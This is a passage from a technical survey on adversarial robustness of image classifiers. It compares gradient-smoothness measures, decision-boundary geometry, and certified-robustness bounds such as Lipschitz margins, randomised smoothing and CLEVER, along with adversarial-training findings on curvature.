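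Yue and colleagues ran DeepFool on their five classifiers. It needed more than ten times as many iterations on the G-filter model as on the others, which they took as evidence that the filter warps the geometry around each image into something like a deep well. Needing many iterations does suggest that the gradient is a poor guide to the boundary, but the boundary itself could still be flat. The attack also computed its gradients without the filter but checked for success with it, so its steps were partly directed toward the wrong boundary.

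### A rippled boundary with steady gradients

The opposite mistake is possible too. Take

$$F = y - 0.01\sin(100x).$$

The boundary is now a wavy line with ripples 0.01 high, one every 0.063. Its curvature reaches 100 at the crests, where it bends like a circle of radius 0.01. The raw gradient, $(-\cos 100x,\; 1)$, tilts up to 45 degrees to either side of vertical. Averaging it over noise with $\sigma = 0.05$ multiplies the cosine by $e^{-12.5}$, or about four millionths, so the smoothed gradient points almost straight up everywhere and the boundary looks straight.

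The mean resultant length $R$ still detects some disagreement between the noisy copies, but it doesn't rescue the comparison:

| Measured with $\sigma = 0.05$ and many copies | $x(2 + \sin 50y)$, at $x = 0.1$ | $y - 0.01\sin(100x)$ |
|---|---|---|
| Decision boundary | Straight | Rippled |
| Largest swing of the raw gradient | 71° | 45° |
| Largest swing of the smoothed gradient | 6° | 0.0002° |
| Mean resultant length $R$ | 0.59 | 0.83 |

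By all three gradient measures, the classifier with the rippled boundary looks smoother.

Missing these ripples may not matter much for robustness, because they change the distance from an image to the boundary by at most 0.01, which is small for an image 0.1 away. But a smoothed gradient that misses them reflects the boundary's rough position and tilt, so it is not a measure of the boundary's complexity.

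### Loss gradients and margin gradients

Both examples use the gradient of the margin, while most studies compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss. With two classes this makes no difference to the direction, because

$$\nabla L = -(1 - p_y)\,\nabla F.$$

With more than two classes, every other wrong class also contributes to the loss gradient, so even at points on the boundary, the gradient need not be perpendicular to it. Suppose the true class and the runner-up tie at probability 0.4, a third class has probability 0.2, and the three logit gradients are equally long and mutually perpendicular. The loss gradient is then 19 degrees from perpendicular to the boundary.

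If all three logits are linear, moving along the flat boundary between the first two classes can raise the third class's probability from almost zero to one third. The loss gradient turns by 30 degrees on the way, while the margin gradient doesn't turn.

Bell, Geyer and colleagues (2024) checked this on real networks in *Persistent Classification*. They found a point on the boundary, projected 5,000 very close samples onto the boundary, and used these to estimate the perpendicular direction there. Neither the training gradients nor the attack gradients were perpendicular to the boundary. Bell and colleagues point out that this is possible when there are more than two classes.

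### Measuring how the boundary bends

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measured the boundary directly in *Empirical study of the topology and geometry of deep networks*, applying the curvature formula to two small undefended CIFAR-10 networks. For each of 1,000 images, they found the nearest boundary point and computed the curvature there in all directions. The boundary was almost flat in the great majority of directions and clearly curved in only a few.

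Many of the curved directions were the same from image to image. Fawzi and colleagues collected the 200 most important ones from 100 training images. For one network, these 200 directions contained 64% of the length of an adversarial perturbation, compared with 25% for random noise and 10% for the difference between two photographs. The network was also much more sensitive to noise confined to these directions than to noise that avoided them.

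This is a problem for any statistic based on random noise, because the noise lies mostly in directions where the boundary is flat. Only about 6% of its squared length falls in the 200 curved directions, compared with 41% for an adversarial perturbation.

The curvature formula is also undefined at kinks. A ReLU network's decision boundary consists of flat pieces, so it bends only at the kinks where two pieces meet.

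### Scattering points over the boundary

Another approach is to find many points on or near the boundary, often by generating adversarial examples, and look at how they spread out. The eigenvalues of their covariance matrix give the spread in each direction. If $q_i$ is the share of the total spread that belongs to direction $i$, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_i q_i \ln q_i .$$

In two dimensions, points along a straight line have an entropy of 0, because all the spread is in one direction. Points around a circle have an entropy of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Researchers have used this kind of score to test whether networks with simpler boundaries do better on new images.

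Wu, Wang and Cao (2025), in *Evaluation Metrics for Adversarial Robustness Based on the Smoothness of Decision Boundary*, apply the same idea to robustness. Their metric, DBSE, searches for boundary samples, uses a singular value decomposition to measure the spread in each direction, and computes the Shannon entropy. They report that it outperforms six other metrics, including attack success rate and the size of the smallest successful perturbation, and takes 55% less time than a metric based on the distance to the boundary. *RDI* (2025), which proposes a rival metric based on the statistics of a model's features, counters that evaluations based on the decision boundary have low accuracy.

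The contrast between a line and a circle almost disappears in high dimensions. In 3,072 dimensions, points spread evenly over a flat boundary give 3,071 equal eigenvalues, while points spread evenly over a sphere give 3,072, so the two entropies differ by only 0.0003. Real samples are never spread so evenly, so a difference in entropy between two classifiers may come more from where the search found its points than from how the boundary bends.

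### Persistence under noise

Bell and colleagues' own measure, persistence, uses only the labels a classifier gives to noisy copies of an image. It is the largest noise scale up to which at least 70% of the copies keep the image's label. Rescaling the logits or making the gradient rougher doesn't change persistence unless the boundary moves.

For a flat boundary at distance $d$, the share of copies that keep the label is $\Phi(d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. This share equals 0.7 when $\sigma \approx 1.9d$, so persistence is about 1.9 times the distance. A different ratio is a sign that the boundary bends.

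On VGG16, an undefended ImageNet network, the average persistence was 0.0146 for ordinary images and 0.0011 for adversarial ones. That difference alone is weak evidence that the boundary bends, because attacks tend to produce images close to the boundary. Bell and colleagues therefore followed a straight line from a photograph of a goldfinch to an adversarial version of it. Persistence dropped abruptly where the line crossed the boundary. If the boundary were flat, persistence would shrink to zero at the crossing and then grow again at the same rate on the far side, so the abrupt drop suggests that the boundary curves around the adversarial image and leaves it in a narrow pocket.

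The pattern reversed in some very simple networks. In a heavily regularised single-layer network for handwritten digits, adversarial images had an average persistence of 12.22, compared with 1.92 for ordinary images. The attack had to change the images so much that they ended up deep inside the wrong class.

### Boundary thickness

Yang, Khanna and colleagues, in *Boundary thickness and robustness in learning models*, measure how far an image must travel while the classifier changes its mind. They draw a line from an image $x_r$, which the network assigns to class $i$, to an adversarial example $x_s$ of class $j$. The thickness is the average length of the part of this line on which the difference in probability, $p_i - p_j$, lies between two chosen values $\alpha$ and $\beta$:

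$$\Theta = \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x_r - x_s\rVert_2 \int_0^1 \mathbf{1}\{\alpha < p_i(x(s)) - p_j(x(s)) < \beta\}\,ds\right].$$

Here $x(s)$ is the point a fraction $s$ of the way along the line. Yang and colleagues used $\alpha = 0$, which is the boundary, and $\beta = 0.75$, where the classifier is fairly confident.

Among adversarially trained ResNet-18s with different regularisation, those with thicker boundaries had higher robust accuracy and a smaller gap in robust accuracy between training and test images. Distance to the boundary, approximated along an attack direction, didn't separate the more robust networks from the less robust ones.

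However, thickness depends on the classifier's confidence as well as the boundary's position. With these settings, a two-class linear classifier has a thickness of $\ln 7 / \lVert w\rVert_2$ if the line is long enough. The earlier example with $\lVert w\rVert_2 = 5$ has a thickness of 0.39. Multiplying its logits by ten reduces the thickness to 0.039 without moving the boundary.

This may partly explain why their networks had thinner boundaries when trained without weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Networks trained without it tend to have larger logits. A thick boundary also doesn't guarantee robustness. Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, gave thicker boundaries than ordinary training on CIFAR-10, but one Mixup network's robust accuracy was just 2.0% under 20-step PGD at 8/255.

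### Do robust classifiers have simpler boundaries?

Researchers disagree about whether a smooth gradient means a simple decision boundary. Piwek and colleagues computed the exact number of flat pieces in a ReLU network's boundary. They wrote the network as the difference between two convex functions, each the maximum of a set of linear functions, and worked out where the two convex functions are equal. The computation is far too slow for large networks, so they used small ones on two-dimensional toy data. The classes formed interlocking spirals in one dataset and a grid of nine round clusters in the other. The table gives averages over ten networks.

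| Data and training | Boundary pieces | Accuracy | Robustness to noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spirals, ordinary | 377 | 93.6% | 94.3% |
| Spirals, with noise | 272 | 99.2% | 98.1% |
| Spirals, adversarial | 259 | 99.4% | 98.9% |
| Clusters, ordinary | 43 | 100% | 96.4% |
| Clusters, with noise | 41 | 100% | 97.0% |
| Clusters, adversarial | 36 | 100% | 97.2% |

Adversarial training reduced the count by 31% on the spirals and 16% on the clusters. On the spirals, the ordinary networks failed to learn the shape properly in some runs, so part of the difference may come from their poor fit. The squared size of the weights increased on both datasets while the count fell, which supports the argument that the size of a function is a bad proxy for the complexity of its boundary.

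Georgiev, Franken and Mukherjee (2021), in *Heating Up Decision Boundaries*, also found a flatter boundary in larger networks, but with a complication. They put a ball around each test image, just large enough for misclassified points to fill 1% of it, and tested the boundary inside it in two ways.

The first test measures the distance from noisy copies of an image to the decision boundary. If 1% of the copies are misclassified, a typical copy can be at most about $2.33\sigma$ from the boundary, and only a flat boundary reaches this limit. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training and training with noise both brought a Wide ResNet closer to the limit.

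The second test releases a randomly wandering particle from the image and estimates the probability $\psi$ that it touches the misclassified region within a set time. In high dimensions, the ratio of $\psi$ to the region's share of the ball is about 2 for a flat boundary, because a particle that touches a flat boundary is equally likely to finish on either side. A thin spike gives a much higher ratio, since it is easy to touch but has little volume.

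In this test, the defended networks did not consistently produce the ratio expected for a flat boundary. Ratios above 10 made up to 1.3% of the readings after ordinary training, 2.1% after adversarial training and 2.6% after training with noise. Georgiev and colleagues concluded that defences flatten the boundary overall but leave small "wiggles and pockets", and may add a few spikes.

### The argument that robustness needs complexity

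Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones reach the opposite conclusion in *Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training*. Like Piwek and colleagues, they define complexity as the number of linear segments in the boundary, and they prove that a large enough perturbation limit increases this complexity.

Robustness can require a decision boundary to bend even when a straight line separates the classes. For example, two images of one class lie at $(-1, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$, and one image of another class lies at $(0, 0.3)$. The horizontal line $y = 0.15$ separates the classes. If each image's label must also hold within a distance of 0.4, the upper image's region extends down to $(0, -0.1)$, below the line segment that joins the lower two. Any straight boundary with both lower images on one side has the whole segment on that side, so it must cut through the upper image's region. The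 three regions don't overlap, so a robust classifier exists, but its boundary has to bend.

Kienitz and colleagues apply this to real datasets. For each image, they take as many nearest neighbours from another class as there are pixel values, then compute the distance from the image to the convex hull of those neighbours (the set of all their weighted averages). $R^*$ is the smallest of these distances in the dataset. If the nearest point of the hull still belongs to the image's own class, robust training at a limit of $R^*$ or more requires extra segments in that neighbourhood.

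For CIFAR-10, $R^*$ is 0.578. The usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 is smaller, so the proof doesn't apply to it. The ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows changes with an ℓ2 norm of up to 1.74, but it includes the point in question only if the change needed to reach that point is spread over enough pixels.

The proof also implies very little extra complexity. Kienitz and colleagues looked for hull points closer than 1.375, half the smallest distance between any two training images of different classes. They found 132 out of 450,000 combinations of an image and another class. Most of these points were blurred pictures without a recognisable object, so it isn't clear that they have a correct label.

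They then tested thirteen published robust models, and ordinarily trained copies of the same architectures, on the 132 points. The paper's main text gives figures for four of these pairs. In those, the robust models kept the original image's label at 79% to 94% of the points and the ordinary ones at 50% to 62%. This is good evidence that the robust models' boundaries bend around these points. Concluding that their boundaries are more complex overall requires assuming that local complexity adds to the total, an assumption Kienitz and colleagues state explicitly.

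### How both findings can be true

The proof concerns the minimum number of segments a boundary needs, while Piwek and colleagues counted all the segments in actual boundaries. Ordinary training doesn't find the simplest boundary that separates the images, so a defence can remove unneeded segments even if it has to add a few others.

Two wavy lines illustrate this. Let the ordinary boundary be $y = 0.01\sin(100x)$, the rippled line from before, and the robust boundary $y = 0.5\sin(3x)$, a slow wave that swings wide around the images on either side. Suppose a ReLU network draws each wave with eight straight pieces. Over a length of $2\pi$:

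| | Ordinary boundary | Robust boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces it has | 800 | 24 |
| Pieces it needs | 1 | Several |
| Largest curvature of the wave | 100 | 4.5 |

A single straight line could replace the ordinary boundary without moving it by more than 0.01. Replacing the robust boundary with a straight line would move it by up to 0.5 and misclassify images. The robust boundary is therefore more complex in the sense used in the proof, but it is simpler by piece count and curvature.

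Piece count and curvature can also rank boundaries differently. A square has four sides and turns by 90 degrees at each corner, while a regular polygon with 100 sides turns by only 3.6 degrees at each corner. The polygon has 25 times as many pieces but is much closer to a smooth curve, so a defence that rounds off sharp corners could raise the piece count and lower the curvature.

We do not yet know whether real image classifiers behave like the two waves. The exact counts come from two-dimensional data, and the CIFAR-10 evidence comes from wandering particles and 132 unusual points. Adversarial training often makes the loss surface less curved, but the first counterexample shows that a score's curvature away from the boundary does not determine how complex the boundary is.

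### What a slice can show

Many papers simply draw the boundary in a two-dimensional slice, by classifying a grid of images and colouring each point by its label.

Yue and colleagues used $\hat G$, their normalised smoothed gradient from ten noisy copies with $\sigma = 0.02$, as one axis. The other axis was $\hat h$, the part of the raw gradient perpendicular to $\hat G$, also scaled to unit length. They then classified a 41 × 41 grid of images $x + u\hat G + v\hat h$, with $u$ and $v$ each ranging from −0.4 to 0.4 in steps of 0.02.

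Of the five classifiers, only the G-filter had a correctly labelled region that was roughly circular and centred on the image. To quantify this, Yue and colleagues traced the outline of the largest correctly labelled region and calculated two indices. The gravity index is the distance from the outline's centre to the image, and the dispersion index is the standard deviation of the distances from the image to the points of the outline. A perfect circle centred on the image scores zero on both. During 100 iterations of PGD, both indices stayed small for the G-filter and rose quickly for the others.

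Yue and colleagues record a dispersion index of 0, the same as for a perfect circle, when the slice contains no correctly labelled point. The gravity index avoids this problem because it gives a missing region the largest possible value.

A circle in the slice means that the predicted label stays the same for about the same distance in every direction within the plane. The slice would also show a circle if neither axis pointed towards a nearby adversarial example. When Yue and colleagues took gradients through the filter, the circle no longer formed. For defences that preprocess the image, the slices also start from the preprocessed image, so they show the boundary of the network behind the defence, not of the whole system.

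Every slice has limited resolution. With steps of 0.02, the grid would miss ripples 0.01 high, such as those in the second counterexample. Finer steps would fix that, but a slice would still cover only two of the 1,024 dimensions in Yue and colleagues' greyscale images. A harmful direction chosen at random would typically have only about 4% of its length in the plane, so a boundary very close to the image in that direction would probably not appear.

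A slice can misrepresent even the part of the boundary it crosses. The curved side of a cylinder, for example, appears as a circle if the cylinder is cut straight across but as two straight lines if it is cut lengthwise. Given what Fawzi and colleagues found, an undefended network's boundary should look nearly straight in most randomly oriented slices, however sharply it bends in the few directions that matter to an attacker.

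*Decision Boundary Analysis of Adversarial Examples* makes a similar criticism of work that looks only at low-dimensional slices or small balls around an image, and argues for sampling more directions at greater distances. It supports this with OptMargin, an attack whose adversarial examples keep their wrong label under small perturbations, so a check of their immediate surroundings could mistake them for ordinary images.

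## When does smoothness guarantee robustness?

Smooth gradients alone do not guarantee robustness. For example, a two-class linear classifier for CIFAR-10 images might have a margin that gives each of the 3,072 pixel values a weight of 0.01. Its gradient is the same at every input, so $R$, $c$ and $q$ are all exactly 1 and the boundary is flat. But lowering every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ lowers the margin by $30.72\varepsilon$, so an image with a margin of 0.5 reaches the boundary when $\varepsilon = 0.5/30.72 \approx 0.016$. That is about four brightness steps, half the usual ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.

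Erratic gradients don't imply fragility either. Make every weight ten times smaller and add a fine ripple along one direction:

$$m(x) = b + 0.001\sum_i x_i + 0.01\sin(1000\, v\cdot x),$$

where $v$ is a unit vector perpendicular to the weight vector. The ripple's slope reaches 10, about 180 times the length of the weight vector, so the gradient points almost exactly along $v$ and reverses every 0.003. With $\sigma = 0.02$ and many noisy copies, $R$ is only about 0.02. Yet the ripple never changes the margin by more than 0.01. If the rest of the margin is 0.5 at the image, an attacker has to change some pixel values by at least $0.49/3.072 \approx 0.16$, five times the usual limit.

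Both outcomes depend on how large the margin is and how far an attack can lower it. Statistics about gradient direction don't measure either quantity. Valid robustness bounds combine the two.

### Margin divided by Lipschitz constant

Suppose the margin can't fall by more than $K$ per unit of distance anywhere within some ball around an image. After a move of length $\delta$ the margin is still at least $m(x) - K\delta$, so inside that ball the label cannot change before a distance of

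$$\frac{m(x)}{K}.$$

This is a guarantee only if $K$ is a proven upper limit throughout the ball and matches the distance measure used by the attack. *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) proves the bound for a family of distance measures. For an ℓ2 attack, $K$ limits the Euclidean length of the margin gradient, and for an ℓ∞ attack it limits the sum of the absolute derivatives. In the linear example these are 0.554 and 30.72, which give distances of 0.90 and 0.016. The classifier is therefore safe at the usual ℓ2 limit of 0.5 but fails at the usual ℓ∞ limit.

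*Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) uses a version of this guarantee for the whole vector of logits. If that vector changes by at most $L$ per unit of ℓ2 distance, the guaranteed distance is $m(x)/(\sqrt{2}L)$. The factor of $\sqrt{2}$ appears because an attack can lower the true class's logit and raise another class's at the same time.

According to *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025), computing $L$ exactly is NP-hard, so researchers usually multiply the constants of the separate layers to get an upper bound. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated how loose this bound is on a small network without regularisation. It was about 40 times the steepest gradient their search found anywhere. Restricting the search to the neighbourhood of each image increased the estimated safe distance by a factor of only 1.13, which brought it within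 a factor of 1.82 of the smallest perturbation that DeepFool found. Most of the looseness therefore seems to come from multiplying the constants, although a search can miss the steepest point.

One solution is to build every layer so that $L$ is at most 1. This isn't sufficient, because training that ignores the margin gives certificates (proven radii within which the label cannot change) that are correct but close to zero, as *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) points out. Tsuzuku and colleagues therefore added $\sqrt{2}\,rL$ to every wrong logit during training, where $r$ is the desired radius, so that the network has to learn a margin large enough to certify that radius.

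*LipNeXt* (2026) extends Lipschitz-based certification to networks with a billion parameters and improves on earlier methods at nearly every radius. The exception on CIFAR-10 is a radius of 108/255, or about 0.42, where an older method, AOL, certifies 49.0% of images with a clean accuracy of 71.6%. The record accuracy under AutoAttack is much higher, 87.28% at the larger radius of 0.5, partly because it doesn't require a proof of robustness.

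### Adding curvature

A gradient at one image becomes more informative if we also know how fast it changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues derived a bound for a loss that is exactly quadratic near the image. Let $g$ be the gradient, $\nu$ the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, and $\Delta$ the rise in loss that would switch the label. The smallest successful ℓ2 perturbation then has a length of at least

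$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\nu}\left(\sqrt{1 + \frac{2\nu\Delta}{\lVert g\rVert_2^2}} - 1\right).$$

If the loss must rise by 1 and its slope is 1, the distance is 1 at zero curvature and at least 0.36 at a curvature of 10. There is also a proven upper bound, which depends on how much of the gradient lies along the most curved direction. If half the gradient's length lies along that direction, the distance at a curvature of 10 is at most 0.40. So for a given slope and loss, lower curvature means more robustness, as long as the quadratic approximation holds.

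When it doesn't, the formula can be badly wrong. The function $3\max(0,\, x - 0.01)$ from earlier has no slope or curvature at $x = 0$, so the formula implies that no perturbation can raise it, but moving to $x = 0.02$ raises it by 0.03.

The fix is to apply the same formula to the margin and use an upper limit on its curvature across a whole ball, instead of its curvature at the image. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *On Extensions of CLEVER*, proved that this gives a real guarantee within the ball if the classifier has second derivatives. (CLEVER is their robustness score, based on sampled gradients.)

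Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, showed how to calculate such a limit from a network's weights. With $F$ as the difference between two logits and $x_0$ as the original image, they minimise

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0\rVert_2^2 + \eta F(x).$$

If $\eta$ is small enough compared with the curvature limits, this function is convex and an ordinary search finds its true minimum. Choosing the best allowed $\eta$ gives a certified distance. If the minimum also lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest boundary point. On handwritten digits, this happened for 44% of images with a two-layer network but only 20% with a four-layer one. Curvature limits that are far too high make the certificate useless, so Singla and Feizi also penalised them during training.

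These bounds can also be far smaller than the true distance to the boundary. In the rippled example, the nearest boundary is at least 8.8 away in ℓ2 distance. At a point where the ripple is steepest, the Lipschitz bound certifies a radius of only 0.05, and the curvature bound, with a maximum curvature of 10,000, certifies 0.009. A very small certified radius is therefore not evidence that a classifier is fragile.

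### Gradient size and the number of pixels

Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, asked why gradients are large enough to cause trouble in the first place. They measured size by the sum of the absolute derivatives, which predicts the effect of a small ℓ∞ attack. Their explanation starts with a single neuron connected to $d$ pixel values. To keep signals at a steady size, programmers usually give its initial weights a variance of about $1/d$. A typical weight then has a size of about $1/\sqrt{d}$, and the sum over $d$ of them grows as

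$$d \times \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}} = \sqrt{d}.$$

For a CIFAR-10 image, $1/\sqrt{d}$ is 0.018, so the weights of 0.01 in the fragile linear classifier aren't unusually large.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same growth for deep ReLU networks of almost any layout. The proof assumes that the weights are random and uncorrelated, and that each ReLU layer blocks half of its inputs regardless of the weights. Training breaks these assumptions, so the researchers also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to as many as 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, which adds no information. The sum of absolute derivatives still grew linearly with $\sqrt{d}$, which is eight times as large for the biggest images as for the originals. Vulnerability rose too, while clean accuracy stayed the same. Strong enough adversarial training removed most of the growth but also lowered accuracy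 somewhat.

They also found that average gradient size almost determined vulnerability across CIFAR-10 networks trained in different ways. But that test used perturbations of at most 0.5% of the pixel range, or about 1.3 brightness steps, and the image-size tests used a limit of only a fifth of a step. The gradient is much more likely to predict the loss accurately at those distances than at 8/255, which is eight steps. The result also concerns the gradient's length, not its roughness.

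### Averaging the classifier itself

Randomised smoothing gets a guarantee without knowing anything about the network's gradients. It replaces a classifier $f$ with a new one, $g$, which returns the label that $f$ most often gives to noisy copies of the image. Suppose $f$ gives the most common label with probability $p_A$ and the runner-up with probability $p_B$. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that $g$ keeps its label within an ℓ2 radius of

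$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big),$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.25$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, this is $0.125 \times (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.32$.

The proof uses the worst-case $f$. Among all classifiers that give 90% of the noisy copies one label, the one that loses its majority after the smallest change to the image has a flat boundary perpendicular to that change. The boundary is $1.28\sigma = 0.32$ from the image, which leaves 10% of the copies on the far side. Moving the image 0.32 toward the boundary puts half the copies on each side. The theorem's radius can also be read as a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant, because after averaging, $\Phi^{-1}$ of a class's probability changes by at most $1/\sigma$ per unit of distance, however jagged $f$ is.

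For a two-class linear classifier, $g$ is identical to $f$ and the certificate equals the true distance to the boundary, which is 0.90 in ℓ2 for the fragile example. The certificate is correct, but it doesn't cover an ℓ∞ attack at 8/255, which can move a CIFAR-10 image by an ℓ2 distance of 1.74. An ℓ2 radius of 0.32 covers every ℓ∞ change only up to $0.32/\sqrt{3072} \approx 0.006$, or about 1.5 brightness steps.

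The probabilities have to be estimated by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance of a false certificate. Even if every copy gets the same label, that sample size limits the radius to about $3.8\sigma$, or 0.95 at $\sigma = 0.25$. On ImageNet they certified 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, with a clean accuracy of 67%. *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 GPU-hours.

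Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, raised the ImageNet figure to 56% by attacking $g$ during training. On CIFAR-10, the certified share at a radius of 0.5 rose from 43% to 57%.

### Why averaged gradients certify nothing

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier $g$. It covers the original network $f$ only in special cases, such as when $f$ is linear, even though averaging $f$'s gradients is a similar operation to smoothing. For example, suppose $f$ classifies everything near an image correctly except in a ball of radius 0.01 centred 0.05 from the image. With $\sigma = 0.25$, the noisy copies are about 14 away from the image, and practically none land in that ball. All 100,000 copies get the right label, so $g$ has a certified radius of 0.95. The gradients at the copies can also agree perfectly.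 But $f$ has an adversarial example at a distance of 0.05, and anyone who measures $f$ with averaged gradients and then deploys it without averaging gets none of the certified protection.

The smoothed gradient $G$ isn't even the gradient of the loss that $g$'s averaged probabilities would give. Salman and colleagues distinguish the average of the losses from the loss of the average probability. If $p_i$ is the true class's probability at copy $i$ and $g_i$ is the cross-entropy gradient there, the second has the gradient

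$$\nabla\left(-\log \frac{1}{m}\sum_i p_i\right) = \frac{\sum_i p_i\, g_i}{\sum_i p_i}.$$

This weights each copy by the probability the network gives the correct class, whereas $G$ weights all copies equally. With two copies at probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, the weights are 98% and 2% instead of 50% each. Cohen and colleagues had little success attacking $g$ through the average loss, and Salman and colleagues got a stronger attack by using the loss of the average probability.

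### CLEVER and an estimate of a bound

CLEVER estimates a robustness bound from sampled gradients without changing the classifier. Weng and colleagues drew 500 batches of 1,024 random points from a ball of radius 5 around an image and computed the margin gradient at each point. They kept the largest gradient norm in each batch and fitted a reverse Weibull distribution to those 500 values. The distribution's finite upper endpoint is their estimate of the local Lipschitz constant. The CLEVER score is the margin divided by this estimate, capped at 5.

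Since the score should be a lower limit on the distance to an adversarial example, it is too high if an attack succeeds at a shorter distance. In ℓ2 tests with three ImageNet networks, this happened for at most 4% of images with MobileNet and ResNet-50, but for up to 25% with Inception-v3. Weng and colleagues note that the overestimates were fairly small. The sampling may partly explain them, because nearly all random points in such a ball lie far from the image, as noisy copies do, while the attack takes place close to it.

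Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, raised the more basic objection that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". If a staircase function is placed in front of an undefended network to round each pixel value to one of 255 levels, the network behaves almost exactly as before. But its gradient is now zero at practically every sampled point, so CLEVER gives it the highest possible score.

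A staircase function has jumps and therefore no Lipschitz constant, so CLEVER's theory does not apply to it. Goodfellow replaced the jumps with very narrow ramps, which satisfy the theory. If the input is a single pixel and the ramps cover one millionth of its range, there is about a 60% chance that all 512,000 samples miss the ramps, even though the slope on them is a million times the average. Rounding inside a computer can have a similar effect, and CLEVER does not detect when this happens.

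Weng and colleagues replied in *On Extensions of CLEVER* that the score was meant for evaluators who know how the classifier works. It uses logits, which avoids the vanishing gradients of a saturated softmax, and the random points it samples may fall outside a small masked region. For a staircase function, they ignore the rounding when computing the gradient, which is the usual workaround. Neither bit-depth reduction nor JPEG compression produced a falsely high score when they tested this on a DenseNet-121 with 100 ImageNet images. For attacks towards the runner-up class, the average score was 0.142 without preprocessing, 0.102 with a reduction to 3 bits and 0.115 with JPEG compression.

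The reply deals with masking that the evaluator has already identified. Goodfellow had accepted that removing a known staircase could give reasonable estimates, but his objection about unnoticed failures still stands. CLEVER's curvature version has the same weakness because it also estimates the largest curvature in the ball from samples.

### Recent theory on the boundary

Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026), in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*, leave gradients out and ask how many inputs are close to the boundary. For a two-class classifier $f$, let $B_r(f)$ be the probability that a random input has a differently labelled point within an ℓ2 distance $r$. Let $E_0$ be the classifier's ordinary error rate minus the lowest possible one, and $E_r$ its error rate under attack minus that same minimum. They proved that

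$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(E_0 + B_r\big) \le E_r \le E_0 + B_r .$$

For example, if $E_0$ is 2% and $B_r$ is 10%, $E_r$ is between 6% and 12% for any classifier and any distribution of inputs. Ripples in the boundary that are much smaller than $r$ barely affect $B_r$, but large folds through a region with many inputs can raise it considerably.

They then worked out the best error that any learning method can achieve in the worst case, given $n$ training examples. The answer depends on $\eta(x)$, the true probability that an input $x$ belongs to the first class. Suppose $\eta$ has smoothness $\beta_j$ along coordinate $j$ (roughly, how many derivatives it has). The error has one part that shrinks as $n$ grows and another that comes from the attack. The first depends on the harmonic mean of the $\beta_j$, while the second depends only on the smallest, $\beta_-$. When $\beta_-$ is low enough, the attack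 part is proportional to

$$r^{\,\beta_-(1+\alpha)/(\beta_-+1)},$$

where a larger $\alpha$ means that fewer inputs have nearly even odds. With $\alpha = 0.5$, a tenfold reduction in $r$ cuts this part by a factor of 5.6 if $\beta_- = 1$, but only 3.2 if $\beta_- = 0.5$. Extra smoothness in the other directions doesn't help. For larger values of $\beta_-$ the attack part becomes proportional to $r$, apart from a logarithmic factor at the transition.

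The reason is that where $\eta$ briefly crosses one half and comes back, every classifier must either keep the same label and misclassify some inputs, or change the label and leave inputs on both sides open to attack. This trade-off remains even if the learner knows $\eta$ exactly. It also means that the most accurate method on ordinary inputs may not be the most robust. In one example, the best achievable error under attack shrinks as $n^{-3/8}$, but only as $n^{-1/3}$ if the method must also have the best possible accuracy on ordinary inputs.

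"Smoothness" here describes the true probabilities in the data, so a smooth gradient in a trained network doesn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. The rates also assume that inputs fill the whole cube of possible values with a density that is never close to zero, which natural images don't do. Zhang and colleagues experimented with only one to three input dimensions and leave open whether the theory helps explain why neural networks are more sensitive in some directions than in others.

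## Do defended classifiers have smoother gradients than undefended ones?

Networks trained to resist attacks usually have much smaller input gradients than undefended ones, and their loss surfaces curve less. Few studies have measured whether their gradients also point in more similar directions at nearby inputs, so that is less clear. These findings apply only to defences that change how a network is trained, since preprocessing and randomness can alter the gradient without changing the network.

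### Curvature before and after adversarial training

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned undefended ResNet-18 networks on adversarial examples made with DeepFool, using CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers. Starting from trained networks made it easier to attribute any change to the adversarial examples. The researchers then estimated all 3,072 eigenvalues of the loss's Hessian at 100 test images, using finite differences of the gradient. Before fine-tuning, a few eigenvalues were very large and most were close to zero. Afterwards, the large ones were much smaller.

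When the loss is nearly linear, one gradient is almost as useful to an attacker as twenty, so extra attack steps lower accuracy only slightly. At a limit of 4/255, the undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy was 38.0% under one-step FGSM and 0.2% under 20-step PGD. The fine-tuned network's accuracy dropped much less, from 61.0% to 56.9%.

Lower curvature could still have been a side effect of some other change that made the network robust. To test this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues left out the adversarial examples and penalised curvature directly. Their method, CURE (short for curvature regularisation), adds this term to the training loss:

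$$\big\lVert \nabla_x L(x + hz) - \nabla_x L(x) \big\rVert_2^2 .$$

Here $z$ is the sign of the gradient, scaled to length 1, and $h$ is the distance between the two points. They fine-tuned undefended networks with this penalty for 20 passes through the data and attacked them with 20-step PGD at 8/255. The figures for adversarial training come from Mądry and colleagues.

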